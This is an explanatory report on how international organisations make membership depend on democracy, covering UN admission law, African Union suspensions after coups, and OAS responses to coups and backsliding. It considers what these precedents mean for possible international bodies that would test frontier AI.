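# Democracy as a condition of membership in international organisations, and its use in AI governance

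## What it means to make membership depend on democracy

Most international organisations admit states regardless of how those states choose their rulers, but a few make membership depend on democracy. The European Union admits only democracies, and the African Union, the Organization of American States and the Commonwealth (an association mostly of former British territories) can suspend a member whose government has taken power by force. A treaty or charter term that ties membership rights to democratic government is usually called a democracy clause. Most of these clauses date from the years after the Cold War. Governments now face the choice of whether to make democracy a condition of membership in international AI bodies, which are young and have unsettled membership rules.

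A body that tests frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) and shares the results among governments already exists in a loose form. Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI (2026), lists ten members of a network for the science of AI evaluation: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not on the list, although it has about 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, against roughly 75% for the United States, according to a UN scientific panel whose findings Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) summarise in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. If governments turned such a network into a treaty organisation with binding duties, they would have to decide whether to admit China, a one-party state. If the army of an existing member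 seized power, the other members would have to decide whether to go on sharing test results with the generals. Both decisions concern autocracies, but they involve different legal acts, because China would be an applicant that has promised nothing yet, while cutting off the generals would take rights from a state that is already bound.

### Entry, suspension, expulsion and credentials

An entry condition is a standard that a state must meet before it may join. A state that fails it gains no rights and takes on no duties. If China were outside the imagined AI body, it could not vote on testing rules or read the shared results, and it would not have to report to the members or admit inspectors. An entry condition stops applying once a state has joined, unless another rule requires members to keep meeting the standard.

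Suspension is the temporary loss of some or all membership rights while the state remains a member. Under Article 5 of the United Nations Charter, whose wording is typical, the General Assembly may suspend a state from exercising "the rights and privileges of membership", but nothing in the Article lifts the state's obligations. Article 19 sets a milder penalty. A member whose unpaid contributions reach the amount due for two full years loses its vote in the Assembly but still owes the money. If an AI body suspended a state ruled by a junta, the state would lose its vote, but inspectors would keep their legal right to enter its data centres. A junta with no say in the rules might still refuse to let them in.

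Expulsion ends membership by decision of the organisation, along with the duties that came with it. The UN Charter partly addresses this loss of duties in Article 2, which requires the UN to ensure that non-members also respect its principles so far as peace requires.

The least familiar instrument is the refusal of credentials, the documents in which a government names its delegates. The state remains a member, but the organisation does not accept that these delegates represent it, and either leaves the seat empty or gives it to a rival delegation. The UN has faced this choice over several contested governments. The state's duties continue, even though the people who control its territory are not represented.

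The procedure for excluding a state matters as much as the effect of excluding it. Suspending or expelling a UN member requires a recommendation from the Security Council, which any of the five permanent members can veto, and then the agreement of two thirds of the voting members of the General Assembly. China, as a permanent member, could block its own suspension. The Assembly decides on credentials under its own rules of procedure, so no veto applies.

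### Coups, backsliding and conduct abroad

Three different events can lead members to act against a government, and people often run them together.

An unconstitutional change of government means taking or keeping power in a way that breaks the constitution. A coup is the clearest example, but refusing to leave office after losing an election also counts. *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), Freedom House's annual scoring of every country on a 100-point scale, records two coups in Africa during 2025. In Guinea-Bissau, armed men stormed the election commission's office and destroyed ballots, and in Madagascar, officers ousted the elected government. A coup has a date and known perpetrators, so it is a workable trigger for a rule such as the African Union's.

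Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of courts, media, elections or other checks by an elected government. It can do as much damage as a coup without clearly breaking any law. Madagascar, which had a coup, lost 5 points in the Freedom House scores for 2025. So did El Salvador, where an elected legislature abolished presidential term limits by constitutional reform and the authorities drove journalists into exile. A membership clause written for coups would apply to Madagascar but not to El Salvador. Hungary's score fell from 93 to 65 between 2005 and 2025, more than three times the 8 points Guinea-Bissau lost in the year of its coup. Because Hungary lost less than a point and a half a year on average, it is hard to say when its partners should have acted.

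Researchers have the same difficulty. In *Democracy Report 2026*, from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) look for annual changes of more than 0.01 on an index of electoral democracy that runs from 0 to 1. They declare an episode of decline only when such changes add up to more than 0.1, and then date its start to the year the slide began. An organisation that waited for this evidence would learn of a decline well after it began. Backsliding can also be fast. The same team counts only six one-year falls in liberal democracy since 2000 that were larger than that of the United States in 2025, and five of those six were military coups. Backsliding differs from a coup more in the legal form of the change than in its speed or size.

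Rules about a state's conduct abroad are also distinct from a requirement that it be democratic. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in 2022 over the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, having kept it as a member through years of growing repression at home. The sanctions in the United Nations Charter also concern how states treat each other. Article 5 applies to a state against which the Security Council has taken preventive or enforcement action, and Article 6 to one that has "persistently violated" the Charter's principles, which concern matters such as the use of force and the peaceful settlement of disputes. Neither article requires a member to hold elections. Whether a state is a democracy does not determine whether it will invade its neighbours, so an organisation that wants to punish aggression needs a separate rule against it.

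### Regime type and conduct

The same distinction applies to membership tests, which can be based on a state's regime type or its conduct. Regime type is the way a state is governed, above all whether its people can choose and remove their rulers in free elections. A conduct condition tests what a state does in the regulated field, whatever its form of government. For an AI body, that might mean reporting large training runs, letting inspectors into data centres or protecting the files that make up a trained model from theft. A state could meet or fail these requirements whether it is a democracy or an autocracy.

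A government can start admitting inspectors next month, but a one-party state cannot pass a test of democracy without risking its hold on power. Outsiders can observe elections because they take place in public, whereas checking what happens inside a laboratory requires access that the state may refuse.

Some AI groupings apply neither test. By August 2026 the US State Department had drafted a letter warning partner countries that they would lose their place in a US-led AI coalition if they also joined China's, according to *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), a news report based on a Reuters story. China's body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, was launched in July 2026 with 29 founding members, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, according to *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) in China Economic Review.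 The draft letter makes membership depend on alignment with the United States. Kazakhstan, the one country known to have joined both sides, had a place in the American initiative although Nord and colleagues class it as an autocracy. They also class Singapore, a member of the AI evaluation network, as an autocracy. China's absence from a grouping is therefore poor evidence that the grouping has a democratic standard.

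### The universal baseline

Unlike organisations with a democracy clause, the United Nations does not require its members to be democracies. Article 2 of its Charter bases the organisation on "the sovereign equality of all its Members", and each member has one vote in the General Assembly. The founding states, including the Soviet Union, became members by signing and ratifying the Charter. Article 4 opens membership to "all other peace-loving states" that accept the Charter's obligations and, in the organisation's judgment, are able and willing to carry them out. The Charter includes human rights in the UN's purposes but does not contain the word "democracy".

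In 1947 the Soviet Union refused to support the admission of Italy and Finland to the United Nations unless Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania were admitted too. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether members could add conditions of their own. In *Conditions of Admission of a State to Membership in the United Nations* (1948), the Court answered by nine votes to six that they could not. It found five conditions in Article 4 of the Charter. The applicant must be a state, be peace-loving, accept the obligations of the Charter, be able to carry them out, and be willing to do so. The Court considered this list exhaustive, so no member may make its consent depend on anything else.

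Some objected that the Security Council and the General Assembly, as political organs, must be free to weigh political expediency. The Court replied that a political organ is still bound by the treaty that created it. It reasoned that if the listed conditions were only a minimum, members would have a practically unlimited power to add new ones.

The ruling still lets members consider any factor that they can "reasonably and in good faith" connect with the five conditions, which the Court called "very elastic". A member might argue that a particular dictatorship is not peace-loving or cannot keep its promises. It would have to argue this about each applicant individually, because a general refusal to admit dictatorships would amount to a sixth condition. The judges also accepted that they could not control a member's private reasons for its vote, only the conditions it states openly.

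The opinion is advisory and interprets one article of one treaty. Founders of other organisations can still write democracy into their entry rules, and several have done so. The opinion's method of looking first at the text also applies to other organisations. If the founders of an AI body listed only conduct conditions and called the list complete, a member that later demanded free elections would meet the same objection that the Soviet Union met in 1948.

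### Who counts as a democracy

Governments usually judge for themselves whether a country is a democracy, but two indices dominate the public debate, and they set different thresholds for what counts as one.

Freedom House (2026), a research and advocacy group based in Washington, scores each country from 0 to 4 on 25 questions. Ten concern political rights, for up to 40 points, and fifteen concern civil liberties, for up to 60. The labels Free, Partly Free and Not Free come from the two totals, weighted equally. Freedom House separately calls a country an "electoral democracy" if it gets at least 7 of the 12 points for its electoral process, 20 of the 40 for political rights and 30 of the 60 for civil liberties. A country with 31 points for political rights and 29 for civil liberties therefore does not qualify, despite a total of 60, while one with 20 and 30 can qualify with 50.

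A country will usually lose the label after a coup. Freedom House does not treat a leader installed by a coup as freely elected, even if the coup was bloodless and removed a tyrant, and it does not treat an appointed legislature as freely elected either. If analysts gave zero for both, the one remaining question about elections could add at most 4 of the 7 points the country would need.

Nord and colleagues sort countries into four types, using judgments that V-Dem collects from more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. A closed autocracy has no multiparty elections for the executive. An electoral autocracy holds them, but they are not free or fair enough. An electoral democracy has free and fair elections and adequate freedom of expression and association. A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that can restrain the executive, and equal protection under the law. At the end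 of 2025, V-Dem counted 87 democracies and 92 autocracies. Democracy Without Borders, a campaigning organisation, reports 106 electoral democracies among 195 countries, based on Freedom House's data.

Part of that gap comes from coverage. Freedom House rates Tonga and Nauru as Free, and neither appears in V-Dem's table. The rest comes from differences in method. Freedom House adds up points, so strength in one area can make up for weakness in another once a country has cleared the minimums, and its civil liberties questions also cover property rights and domestic violence. V-Dem separates democracies from autocracies using a narrower set of electoral freedoms. Freedom House's analysts and advisers resolve their disagreements through discussion and publish a single score, while V-Dem reports a margin of error and marks countries whose margin crosses the line as a "grey zone". These are 13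 democracies that might be autocracies and 8 autocracies that might be democracies, so the true number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. Kenya, a member of the AI evaluation network, is one of the 13.

The choice of index matters for states near the threshold, but not for China, which scores 9 out of 100 with Freedom House and which V-Dem classifies as a closed autocracy. Both indices are published once a year, so a coup in January 2026 would first show up in the Freedom House scores published in 2027. An annual score may serve as an entry test, but members who have to decide within days whether to suspend a country after a coup need another way to establish the facts.

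### Legitimacy and universality

Whether an AI regime should have a democracy clause depends partly on what makes the regime legitimate, meaning what gives people good reason to accept its authority over them. One account ties legitimacy to democratic government, because only rulers who answer to voters can make commitments in their people's name. Another ties it to inclusion, and its defenders can point to V-Dem's estimate that 74% of the world's people live in autocracies. The dispute continued in 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, described AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes, and China's Foreign Ministry responded with a sharp rebuke. Lim (2026) writes in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Beijing wants an equal say in setting standards.

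Universality can mean participation by all states or, more narrowly, by all states able to cause the harm that a regime is meant to prevent. The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, was universal in the wider sense. Tanner and colleagues call it the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states together. The narrower sense covers far fewer states, and which ones it covers depends on the harm. If the danger comes from the largest AI systems, a safety body that excluded Guinea-Bissau after a coup would remain nearly as universal as before, but a body without China would lack the state with the second-largest share of the computing power.

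## Suspension after a coup: the African Union

The African Union (AU) does not require states to be democratic to join. Any African state may apply, and a simple majority of the members can admit it. The founding treaty's democracy clause applies only to existing members. The penalty for breaching it is suspension, and the treaty does not provide for expulsion. At the AU's summit in February 2026, six of its 55 members were under suspension.

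### How the rule works

The rule took shape in July 2000 with the Organization of African Unity's *Lome Declaration* (2000), which African heads of state adopted two years before the AU replaced that organisation. It lists four unconstitutional changes of government:

- a military coup against a democratically elected government
- an intervention by mercenaries to replace such a government
- the replacement of such a government by armed dissidents or rebels
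- an incumbent's refusal to hand over power to the winner of free, fair and regular elections

Under the declaration, the organisation's leaders condemn the change at once, and the new rulers then have up to six months to restore constitutional order. During that time their government cannot take part in the policy-making meetings, though the state must still pay its contributions. If the rulers still refuse after six months, the other members should add targeted sanctions, such as visa bans and trade restrictions.

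The AU's founding treaty, the Organization of African Unity's *Constitutive Act* (2001), gave the policy a legal basis. Article 4(p) makes rejecting unconstitutional changes of government a principle of the Union. Article 30 bars governments that "come to power through unconstitutional means" from the Union's activities. The Act does not define those means or describe how participation can be restored.

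The African Union's Peace and Security Council decides whether to suspend a state. The AU's heads of state elect the Council's 15 member states for terms of two or three years. Article 7 of the *PSC Protocol*, the treaty that created the Council, empowers it to impose sanctions after an unconstitutional change of government. The Council tries to reach consensus and, if it can't, decides by a two-thirds majority of the members voting. Ten members make a quorum, so seven votes can be enough. No state has a veto, and a Council member whose own situation is under discussion must leave the room after presenting its case.

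The African Union's *African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance*, adopted in 2007, contains the fullest version of the rule, but it binds only the states that have ratified it. Article 23 repeats the Lomé list and adds any change to the constitution or the laws that infringes "the principles of democratic change of government". Article 24 directs the Council to act when events threaten a country's democratic institutions, even if no one has seized power yet. Under Article 25 the Council must suspend a state once it finds that an unconstitutional change has occurred and that diplomacy has failed. The suspended state must still meet its obligations, particularly on human rights, and the AU maintains diplomatic contact with it. Article 26 requires the Council to lift the sanctions once "the situation that led to the suspension is resolved".

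In practice the Council moves faster than the Charter requires. Soldiers seized power in Guinea-Bissau on 26 November 2025, before the electoral commission had announced the results of an election. Two days later the Council heard the country's ambassador and suspended it, without waiting for diplomacy to fail. The AU Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué of the 1315th Meeting (Emergency) of the Peace and Security Council* (2025) called on the officers to let the commission finish its work and the winner take office, and threatened targeted sanctions if they kept interfering. The suspension held, but by March 2026 the Council was discussing preparations for a new presidential election in December, under the people who had stopped the first one. The African Union's newsletter *Peace Dividends* (2026) reports these discussions, and its account of the Council's meetings that spring no longer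 mentions the interrupted count.

### The ban on coup leaders as candidates

Article 25(4) of the Charter bars coup leaders from taking part in the elections that restore democratic order and from holding "any position of responsibility" in their state's political institutions. Without this ban, a general could seize power, write the election rules, win the vote and return to the AU as an elected president, having only missed a few years of meetings.

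The AU has no direct means of enforcing the ban. National authorities decide who may stand for election, and after a coup they answer to the coup's leaders. The AU can refuse to lift the suspension, but Article 26 does not define what counts as resolving the situation. The Council could treat the situation as unresolved while the coup leader remains in office, or it could accept the election as resolving it.

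A government also cannot easily escape the ban by staying out of the Charter, because the AU's heads of state adopted the same ban in February 2010 in a decision that was not limited to the Charter's parties. The AU Peace and Security Council's *Terms of Reference for the PSC Sub Committee on Sanctions* includes that decision among the legal bases for AU sanctions.

### The cases since 2019

The table covers the eight states the Council has suspended since 2019. For states still suspended, the status column gives the AU's most recent step.

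| State | Trigger | Suspended | Status in 2026 | Terms of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan | Army removed the transitional government, 25 October 2021 (an earlier suspension ran from June to September 2019) | October 2021 | Suspended; talks with the AU in November | Elected, civilian-led government |
| Mali | Coups in August 2020 and May 2021 | August 2020, lifted that October; again in June 2021 | Suspended; informal consultation in May | Return to constitutional order; the junta has postponed elections |
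| Guinea | Special forces ousted the president, 5 September 2021 | September 2021 | Readmitted in January | New constitution and presidential election, which the coup leader won |
| Burkina Faso | Coups in January and September 2022 | 31 January 2022 | Suspended; Council review in July | Inclusive transition, with no deadline in the July review |
| Niger | Presidential guard seized the president, 26 July 2023 | August 2023 | Suspended; Council review in July | Same as Burkina Faso |
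| Gabon | Officers ousted the president, 30 August 2023 | August 2023 | Readmitted in April 2025; on the Council since April 2026 | Presidential election, which the coup leader won |
| Madagascar | Officers ousted the president, October 2025 | October 2025 | Suspended; Council review in March | Inclusive and transparent transition |
| Guinea-Bissau | Army seized power, 26 November 2025 | 28 November 2025 | Suspended; Council review in May | At first, completion of the count; later, an election in December 2026 |

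Sudan's government disputes the grounds for its suspension. In allAfrica's *AU Commission Chairperson Expected to Visit Sudan to Discuss Membership* (2026), a report from the Sudanese state news agency, Foreign Minister Mohi-Eddin Salem argues that the army was correcting an untenable situation in 2021, and that the suspension has lost its legal basis because Prime Minister Abdalla Hamdok later resigned constitutionally. But Hamdok resigned in January 2022, after the army had removed and then reinstated him, and his resignation did not produce the elected civilian government that the Council wants.

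The Council refused to lift the suspension in February 2026. JURIST's *African Union condemns ongoing violence and maintains Sudan membership suspension* reports that at the same meeting the Council endorsed a peace plan from Kamil Idris, the prime minister whom the military had installed. Civilian groups led by Hamdok objected. In August, a Council delegation met Sudan's military ruler, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, in Khartoum, and Swahili Today's *African Union Discusses Sudan’s Recovery With Ambassador As Khartoum Visit Is Considered* (2026) describes further talks in November.

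### Egypt, Zimbabwe and Chad

Egypt, one of the AU's largest members, was an early test of the ban on coup leaders standing for election. In July 2013 the army under Abdel Fattah al-Sisi removed Mohamed Morsi, whom Egyptians had elected president a year earlier. The army pointed to the huge crowds that had demanded Morsi's departure, but the Council suspended Egypt within two days. Sisi won a presidential election in May 2014, and the Council readmitted Egypt in June despite the ban.

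The Council never suspended Zimbabwe. In November 2017 soldiers took over the state broadcaster and confined President Robert Mugabe to his home, while their commanders insisted that this was not a coup. Mugabe resigned a week later, as parliament began to impeach him, and his former deputy Emmerson Mnangagwa took office. The AU's chairman at first said that the events looked like a coup, but the organisation later welcomed the resignation. The resignation letter and the impeachment proceedings gave the transfer a legal form, although Mugabe wrote the letter under military guard.

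The African Union's decision not to suspend Chad in 2021 is harder to explain. After President Idriss Déby died in April of wounds from fighting rebels, a military council under his son Mahamat took power and suspended the constitution, under which the speaker of parliament should have become interim president. The Peace and Security Council sent a fact-finding mission, then asked the military rulers to complete a transition within 18 months and not to stand for election. Chad's army was a mainstay of the fight against jihadist groups in the region at the time, which gave other governments a reason to avoid a quarrel. Mahamat Déby stayed on well beyond the 18 months and won the presidency in 2024.

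The Council enforced its rules selectively when it chose not to suspend Zimbabwe or Chad. Both decisions could be defended on the ground that the Lomé list protects only "democratically elected" governments from coups, a description that hardly fits those of Mugabe or the elder Déby. But Article 30 of the Constitutive Act does not require the ousted government to have been elected, and the Council did not apply that limit elsewhere. Within weeks of sparing Chad, it suspended Mali, where officers had overthrown an unelected transitional government, and that October it suspended Sudan in similar circumstances. *Have AU PSC informal consultations impacted post-coup transitions?*, an analysis by the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, finds that the Council "consistently suspended" offenders between 2019 and 2025, but this selective enforcement qualifies that finding.

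### The return of Gabon and Guinea

Gabon's coup leader, Brice Oligui Nguema, won a presidential election in April 2025, and the AU Peace and Security Council lifted the country's suspension that month. Mamady Doumbouya, who led the coup in Guinea, won its presidential election in December 2025. On 22 January 2026 the head of the AU's secretariat, Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, told the Council that Guinea had returned to constitutional order, citing its new constitution and the election. The AU's summary of his remarks, *AUC Chairperson informed AU Peace and Security Council members* (2026), does not mention the ban on coup leaders. The Council readmitted Guinea that month.

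ISS's *Peace & Security Council Report* (2026) notes that Guinea is a party to the Charter and Gabon is not, and describes the AU as "desperate to whitewash" coups. AU members then elected Gabon to the Peace and Security Council, although the Protocol lists respect for constitutional governance among the criteria for a seat. Gabon took its seat in April 2026, less than three years after its coup, and now helps decide whether other governments that took power in coups may return.

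One argument for readmitting Guinea is that it held a vote, while the juntas in Mali and Burkina Faso postponed theirs. If the Council treated all three alike, a junta would have little reason to organise an election. Excluding Guinea until Doumbouya left office might also have taken many years, with no obvious way to make him go. But readmission weakens the deterrent to coups elsewhere. An officer planning a coup can now see that an election he controls will restore his state's full rights, a prospect Article 25(4) was written to remove. Angola's president, who chaired the AU until February 2026, warned against normalising the practice.

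### Why incumbents rarely face suspension

Presidents who change the constitution to stay in power face little risk of suspension under these rules. Cameroon's parliament abolished presidential term limits in 2008. Uganda's did so in 2005, and in 2017 it removed the age limit that would have stopped President Yoweri Museveni from standing again. The AU suspended neither country, and both had seats on the Peace and Security Council in 2026.

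The wording of the rules is partly responsible. The summit that adopted the Lomé Declaration also passed the Organization of African Unity's *Decision on Unconstitutional Changes of Government in Africa*, which deliberately restricted the definition to the four listed situations. Article 30 of the Constitutive Act applies to governments that "come to power" unconstitutionally, and a president who abolishes term limits is already in power. The Charter covers illegal ways of "maintaining power" but sets no term limits. It also requires constitutional amendments to rest on national consensus, "obtained if need be, through referendum", so an incumbent who wins a referendum can claim to have complied. To suspend that government, the Council would have to overrule the country's parliament, its courts and apparently its voters.

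The Council's membership also matters, because governments that have changed their own constitutions, or may want to, have an obvious interest in a narrow rule. ISS reports that Freedom House rates eight of the 15 states serving since April 2026 as Not Free, five as Partly Free, and only South Africa and Lesotho as Free. The Protocol provides for periodic reviews of whether Council members still meet the criteria for a seat. In February 2026 the AU's heads of state dropped a draft request for guidelines on applying those criteria.

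The AU has acted against an incumbent when the facts were clear. In December 2010 it suspended Côte d'Ivoire after President Laurent Gbagbo lost an election and refused to leave. Such a refusal was on the Lomé list, and a certified result showed that he had lost.

The AU's coup rule can be harder to defend when the AU does not also suspend countries whose incumbents extend their own rule. In 2020 Guinea's president, Alpha Condé, used a new constitution to win a third term, and the AU did not suspend the country. When soldiers overthrew Condé in 2021, the Council suspended Guinea within days. A Guinean who had opposed the third term could reasonably conclude that the AU protects presidents more than constitutions. The Lomé Declaration recognises that coups sometimes follow a political crisis in which democratic principles have already broken down.

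### Talking to suspended governments

Suspension excludes a state from the formal meetings in which the AU might persuade its junta to hold elections. Since April 2023 the Council has therefore held informal consultations with suspended states, usually with their ambassadors in Addis Ababa, where the AU is based. The legal basis for these consultations is the Charter, which requires the AU to maintain diplomatic contacts, and the Protocol, which lets the Council consult interested parties informally. The first round included Burkina Faso, Guinea, Mali and Sudan, and the 18th took place on 27 February 2026.

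Diplomats told ISS that the meetings let suspended governments explain their difficulties and gave the Council better information about each transition. Many of those governments had complained that the Council discussed them without hearing from them. But ISS finds that the meetings have little effect on what the juntas do. Mali and Burkina Faso postponed elections they had agreed with the AU, and some governments refused to let AU officials into the country. The Sahel's military rulers want the talks to focus on security, arguing that a return to constitutional order would not last without it.

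ISS blames the lack of pressure behind the talks. It contrasts them with Niger in 2010, Mali in 2012, Burkina Faso in 2015 and The Gambia in 2017, when dialogue was accompanied by a military threat. The comparison has limits, because the West African troops in The Gambia were enforcing the victory of a president-elect whom other governments already recognised. A force entering Niger in 2023 would have faced a junta in control of the army, and two neighbouring military governments had promised to fight on the junta's side.

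By July 2026 the AU Peace and Security Council had taken a conciliatory tone towards the Sahel. Its *Communiqué* (2026) on Burkina Faso and Niger calls for an "expeditious restoration of constitutional order" but sets no date for elections and threatens no sanctions. It commends both countries for progress in relations with their neighbours and in social and economic policy, and asks the AU to develop projects there for young people and women. Under the Lomé timetable, targeted sanctions should have followed after six months, but Burkina Faso had already been suspended for four and a half years.

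In a separate *Communiqué* (2026) from the same day, the AU Peace and Security Council told its sanctions sub-committee to keep monitoring the suspended states until they restore constitutional order. The Council created the sub-committee in 2009 but revived it only in 2024. The sub-committee can recommend individuals for targeted sanctions and advise on when to lift them, but the Council decides.

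### The break with ECOWAS

Regional organisations can impose much heavier penalties. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) is a trade and security bloc whose members also have democratic obligations. In January 2022, after Mali's junta proposed to delay elections by several years, ECOWAS closed its members' borders with Mali, stopped most trade and froze the state's assets at the regional central bank. It lifted those measures in July 2022, after the junta promised elections by early 2024, but the junta later postponed the elections.

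ECOWAS went further after the coup in Niger in July 2023. It closed borders, froze assets, and gave the officers one week to reinstate the president or face possible military force. Nigeria also cut off electricity supplies to Niger. Mali and Burkina Faso said they would treat an attack on Niger as a declaration of war on them. The AU's Peace and Security Council did not support intervention, and ISS notes that the two organisations had also given the junta different ultimatums. The ECOWAS deadline passed without an attack.

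The military governments of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger formed an alliance in September 2023 and announced in January 2024 that they were leaving ECOWAS. They called its sanctions illegal and inhumane, and accused it of serving foreign powers and failing to help them against jihadist groups. ECOWAS lifted most of the sanctions on Niger the following month, but the three governments did not reverse their decision, and their withdrawal took effect in January 2025. None of the three countries had held an election since its coup, and ECOWAS could no longer use membership rights to press for one.

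Sanctions were probably not the only reason the three governments left ECOWAS. They had already turned away from France and towards Russia, and they had formed their alliance before announcing their departure. Still, they left ECOWAS, which had closed their borders and threatened force, but remained in the AU, which had only excluded them from its activities. In July 2026 the AU was encouraging ECOWAS and its three former members to share intelligence and cooperate on border security.

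## When a government falls by legal forms: the Organization of American States and Mercosur

The African Union's list of unconstitutional changes consists mostly of armed seizures of power. Governments also fall, or entrench themselves, through votes in congress and rulings in court, and in Latin America this has been more common than armed seizures since the 1990s. Such cases have come before both the Organization of American States (OAS), which spans the Americas, and Mercosur, a South American trade bloc that Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay founded in 1991.

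Article 4 of the *Charter of the Organization of American States* makes any American state that ratifies the treaty a member. As in the AU, the democracy clause applies only once a state has joined.

### The Inter-American Democratic Charter

The fullest version of that clause is the Inter-American Democratic Charter, which the OAS adopted in Lima on 11 September 2001. Article 3 lists essential elements of representative democracy: respect for human rights, the exercise of power under the rule of law, free and fair elections, a plural party system, and separate and independent branches of government. Article 4 adds freedom of the press, transparency and civilian control of all state institutions. A government that won every election could therefore still fall short of the Charter's standard by controlling the judges.

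The Charter's responses become more severe as the situation worsens.

| Article | Situation | Who can act | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | A government believes its democratic process or its hold on power is at risk | That government | It may ask the OAS for help |
| 18 | Events may affect the democratic process or the legitimate exercise of power | The Secretary General or the Permanent Council, with the government's consent | Visits, a report, a collective assessment and possibly further decisions |
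| 20 | An unconstitutional alteration seriously impairs the democratic order | Any member state or the Secretary General, without the government's consent | The Permanent Council assesses the situation and may try diplomacy; if that fails, or the case is urgent, it calls a special session of the General Assembly |
| 21 | An unconstitutional interruption has occurred and diplomacy has failed | The special session | Suspension, with immediate effect, by two thirds of the member states |
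| 22 | The situation has been resolved | Any member state or the Secretary General may propose a return | The General Assembly lifts the suspension, again by two thirds |

Articles 17 and 18 are of little use against a president who is dismantling the courts, because the OAS deals with the executive, which must request help or agree to it. The judges cannot request it themselves. Suspension is also difficult because it requires the votes of two thirds of all member states, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. When the OAS had 35 members, this meant 24 votes, whereas seven can be enough in the AU's Peace and Security Council. As in the AU, a suspended state keeps its obligations.

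### From Cuba's exclusion to the two triggers

The OAS first excluded a government in January 1962, long before it had a rule for doing so. Its foreign ministers excluded the government of Cuba on the ground that Marxism-Leninism and alignment with the communist bloc were incompatible with the inter-American system. Fourteen of the 21 members voted in favour, including the dictatorships of Paraguay and Nicaragua. Cuba voted against. Six members abstained, including Brazil and Mexico, and a central objection was that nothing in the treaty authorised the exclusion. The ministers acted against Cuba's ideology and alliance rather than its lack of free elections, which some other members did not hold either. The General Assembly revoked the decision in June 2009 and offered Cuba talks about returning, but the Cuban government said it did not want to return.

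The OAS adopted a rule about democracy itself only after the Cold War. Resolution 1080, which Canada's foreign ministry dates to 5 June 1991, provided for an emergency meeting after any "sudden or irregular interruption" of democratic government, but it did not mention suspension. Members added a power to suspend in the Washington Protocol, an amendment to the OAS treaty that they signed in 1992 and that took effect in September 1997. The protocol lets two thirds of the members suspend a state whose democratically constituted government has been overthrown by force.

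Events in Peru had already exposed the weakness of that wording. In April 1992 President Alberto Fujimori closed Congress and suspended the constitution with the army's support. Fujimori already headed the government, so nobody had overthrown it. In 2000 he won a third term in an election that OAS observers refused to endorse. After his fall that year, Peru's new leaders proposed the Democratic Charter, and its drafters included two triggers. The first is an "interruption" of the democratic order, such as a coup. The second is an "alteration" of the constitutional regime, which a government can carry out while remaining in office, so the rule also covers democratic backsliding.

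The Democratic Charter defines neither "interruption" nor "alteration". Article 19 makes both an "insurmountable obstacle" to a government's participation in OAS bodies, but Article 21, which contains the power to suspend, mentions only an interruption. A member that wants to act against an elected strongman can cite Article 19, while a reluctant member can reply that under Article 20 an alteration leads only to diplomacy and whatever else the General Assembly thinks appropriate. The reluctant member can also argue that the Democratic Charter is a resolution, and that the OAS Charter, the treaty that ranks above it, still refers to an overthrow by force.

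### Honduras, 2009 to 2011

On 28 June 2009 Honduran soldiers seized President Manuel Zelaya and flew him to Costa Rica. The coup had some legal cover. The Supreme Court had ordered Zelaya's arrest after he persisted with a poll on rewriting the constitution, even though the courts had forbidden the poll. Congress accepted a resignation letter that Zelaya called a forgery, and swore in its own leader, Roberto Micheletti, as president. But the arrest warrant did not entitle the army to expel Zelaya, and the Honduran constitution prohibits the expulsion of citizens.

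The OAS treated the removal as an interruption. It gave the new authorities 72 hours to restore Zelaya and, when they refused, suspended Honduras on 4 July by a vote of all 33 participating members. This was the first suspension under Article 21. Micheletti's government had tried to pre-empt it the day before by announcing that Honduras was leaving the OAS. The OAS disregarded the announcement because it did not recognise his government.

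Honduras elected a new president, Porfirio Lobo, in November 2009, but the OAS did not readmit the country until June 2011, after Colombia and Venezuela had brokered an agreement that let Zelaya return without facing arrest. Only Ecuador voted against readmission. The OAS therefore required more of Honduras than the AU did of Guinea, where an election was enough. The suspension did not undo the coup, since Zelaya never served out his term. Honduras was also under pressure from the United States, which had cut aid, and from the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, which had paused lending.

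### Members that announce their own exit

Venezuela tested the Charter's second trigger. In March 2017 its Supreme Tribunal took over the powers of the opposition-controlled National Assembly. The judges partly reversed themselves within days, but in April the OAS Permanent Council declared the rulings an unconstitutional alteration. Later that month, President Nicolás Maduro's government gave notice that it was leaving. Under the OAS treaty a withdrawal takes effect after two years, so Venezuela was still a member in June 2018, when the General Assembly passed a resolution that opened the way to suspension. Only 19 states supported the resolution, and suspension itself would have needed 24.

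Maduro's opponents in the OAS could not muster the two thirds needed to suspend his government, but they then found a way to exclude it by a simple majority, through a decision about credentials. Juan Guaidó, the head of the National Assembly, had claimed the interim presidency and cancelled Venezuela's withdrawal from the organisation. In April 2019, weeks before the withdrawal was due to take effect, 18 members of the Permanent Council voted to accept the Assembly's envoy as Venezuela's representative. Maduro's government considered that Venezuela had left, while the OAS still counted it as a member with a different delegation. The envoy could not bind the people who ran the country, and the seat fell vacant after the opposition dissolved its interim government at the start of 2023.

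Nicaragua completed its withdrawal from the OAS in November 2023. President Daniel Ortega's government had jailed seven prospective challengers before the November 2021 election, and 25 OAS members voted to declare that the election lacked democratic legitimacy. Those 25 votes would have been enough to suspend Nicaragua, had the same governments been willing to go that far. A week after the vote, Ortega's government gave notice of withdrawal, and in April 2022 it closed the OAS office in Managua without waiting for the two-year notice period to end. Guaidó had cancelled Venezuela's withdrawal, but no rival Nicaraguan authority had the recognition needed to cancel Nicaragua's.

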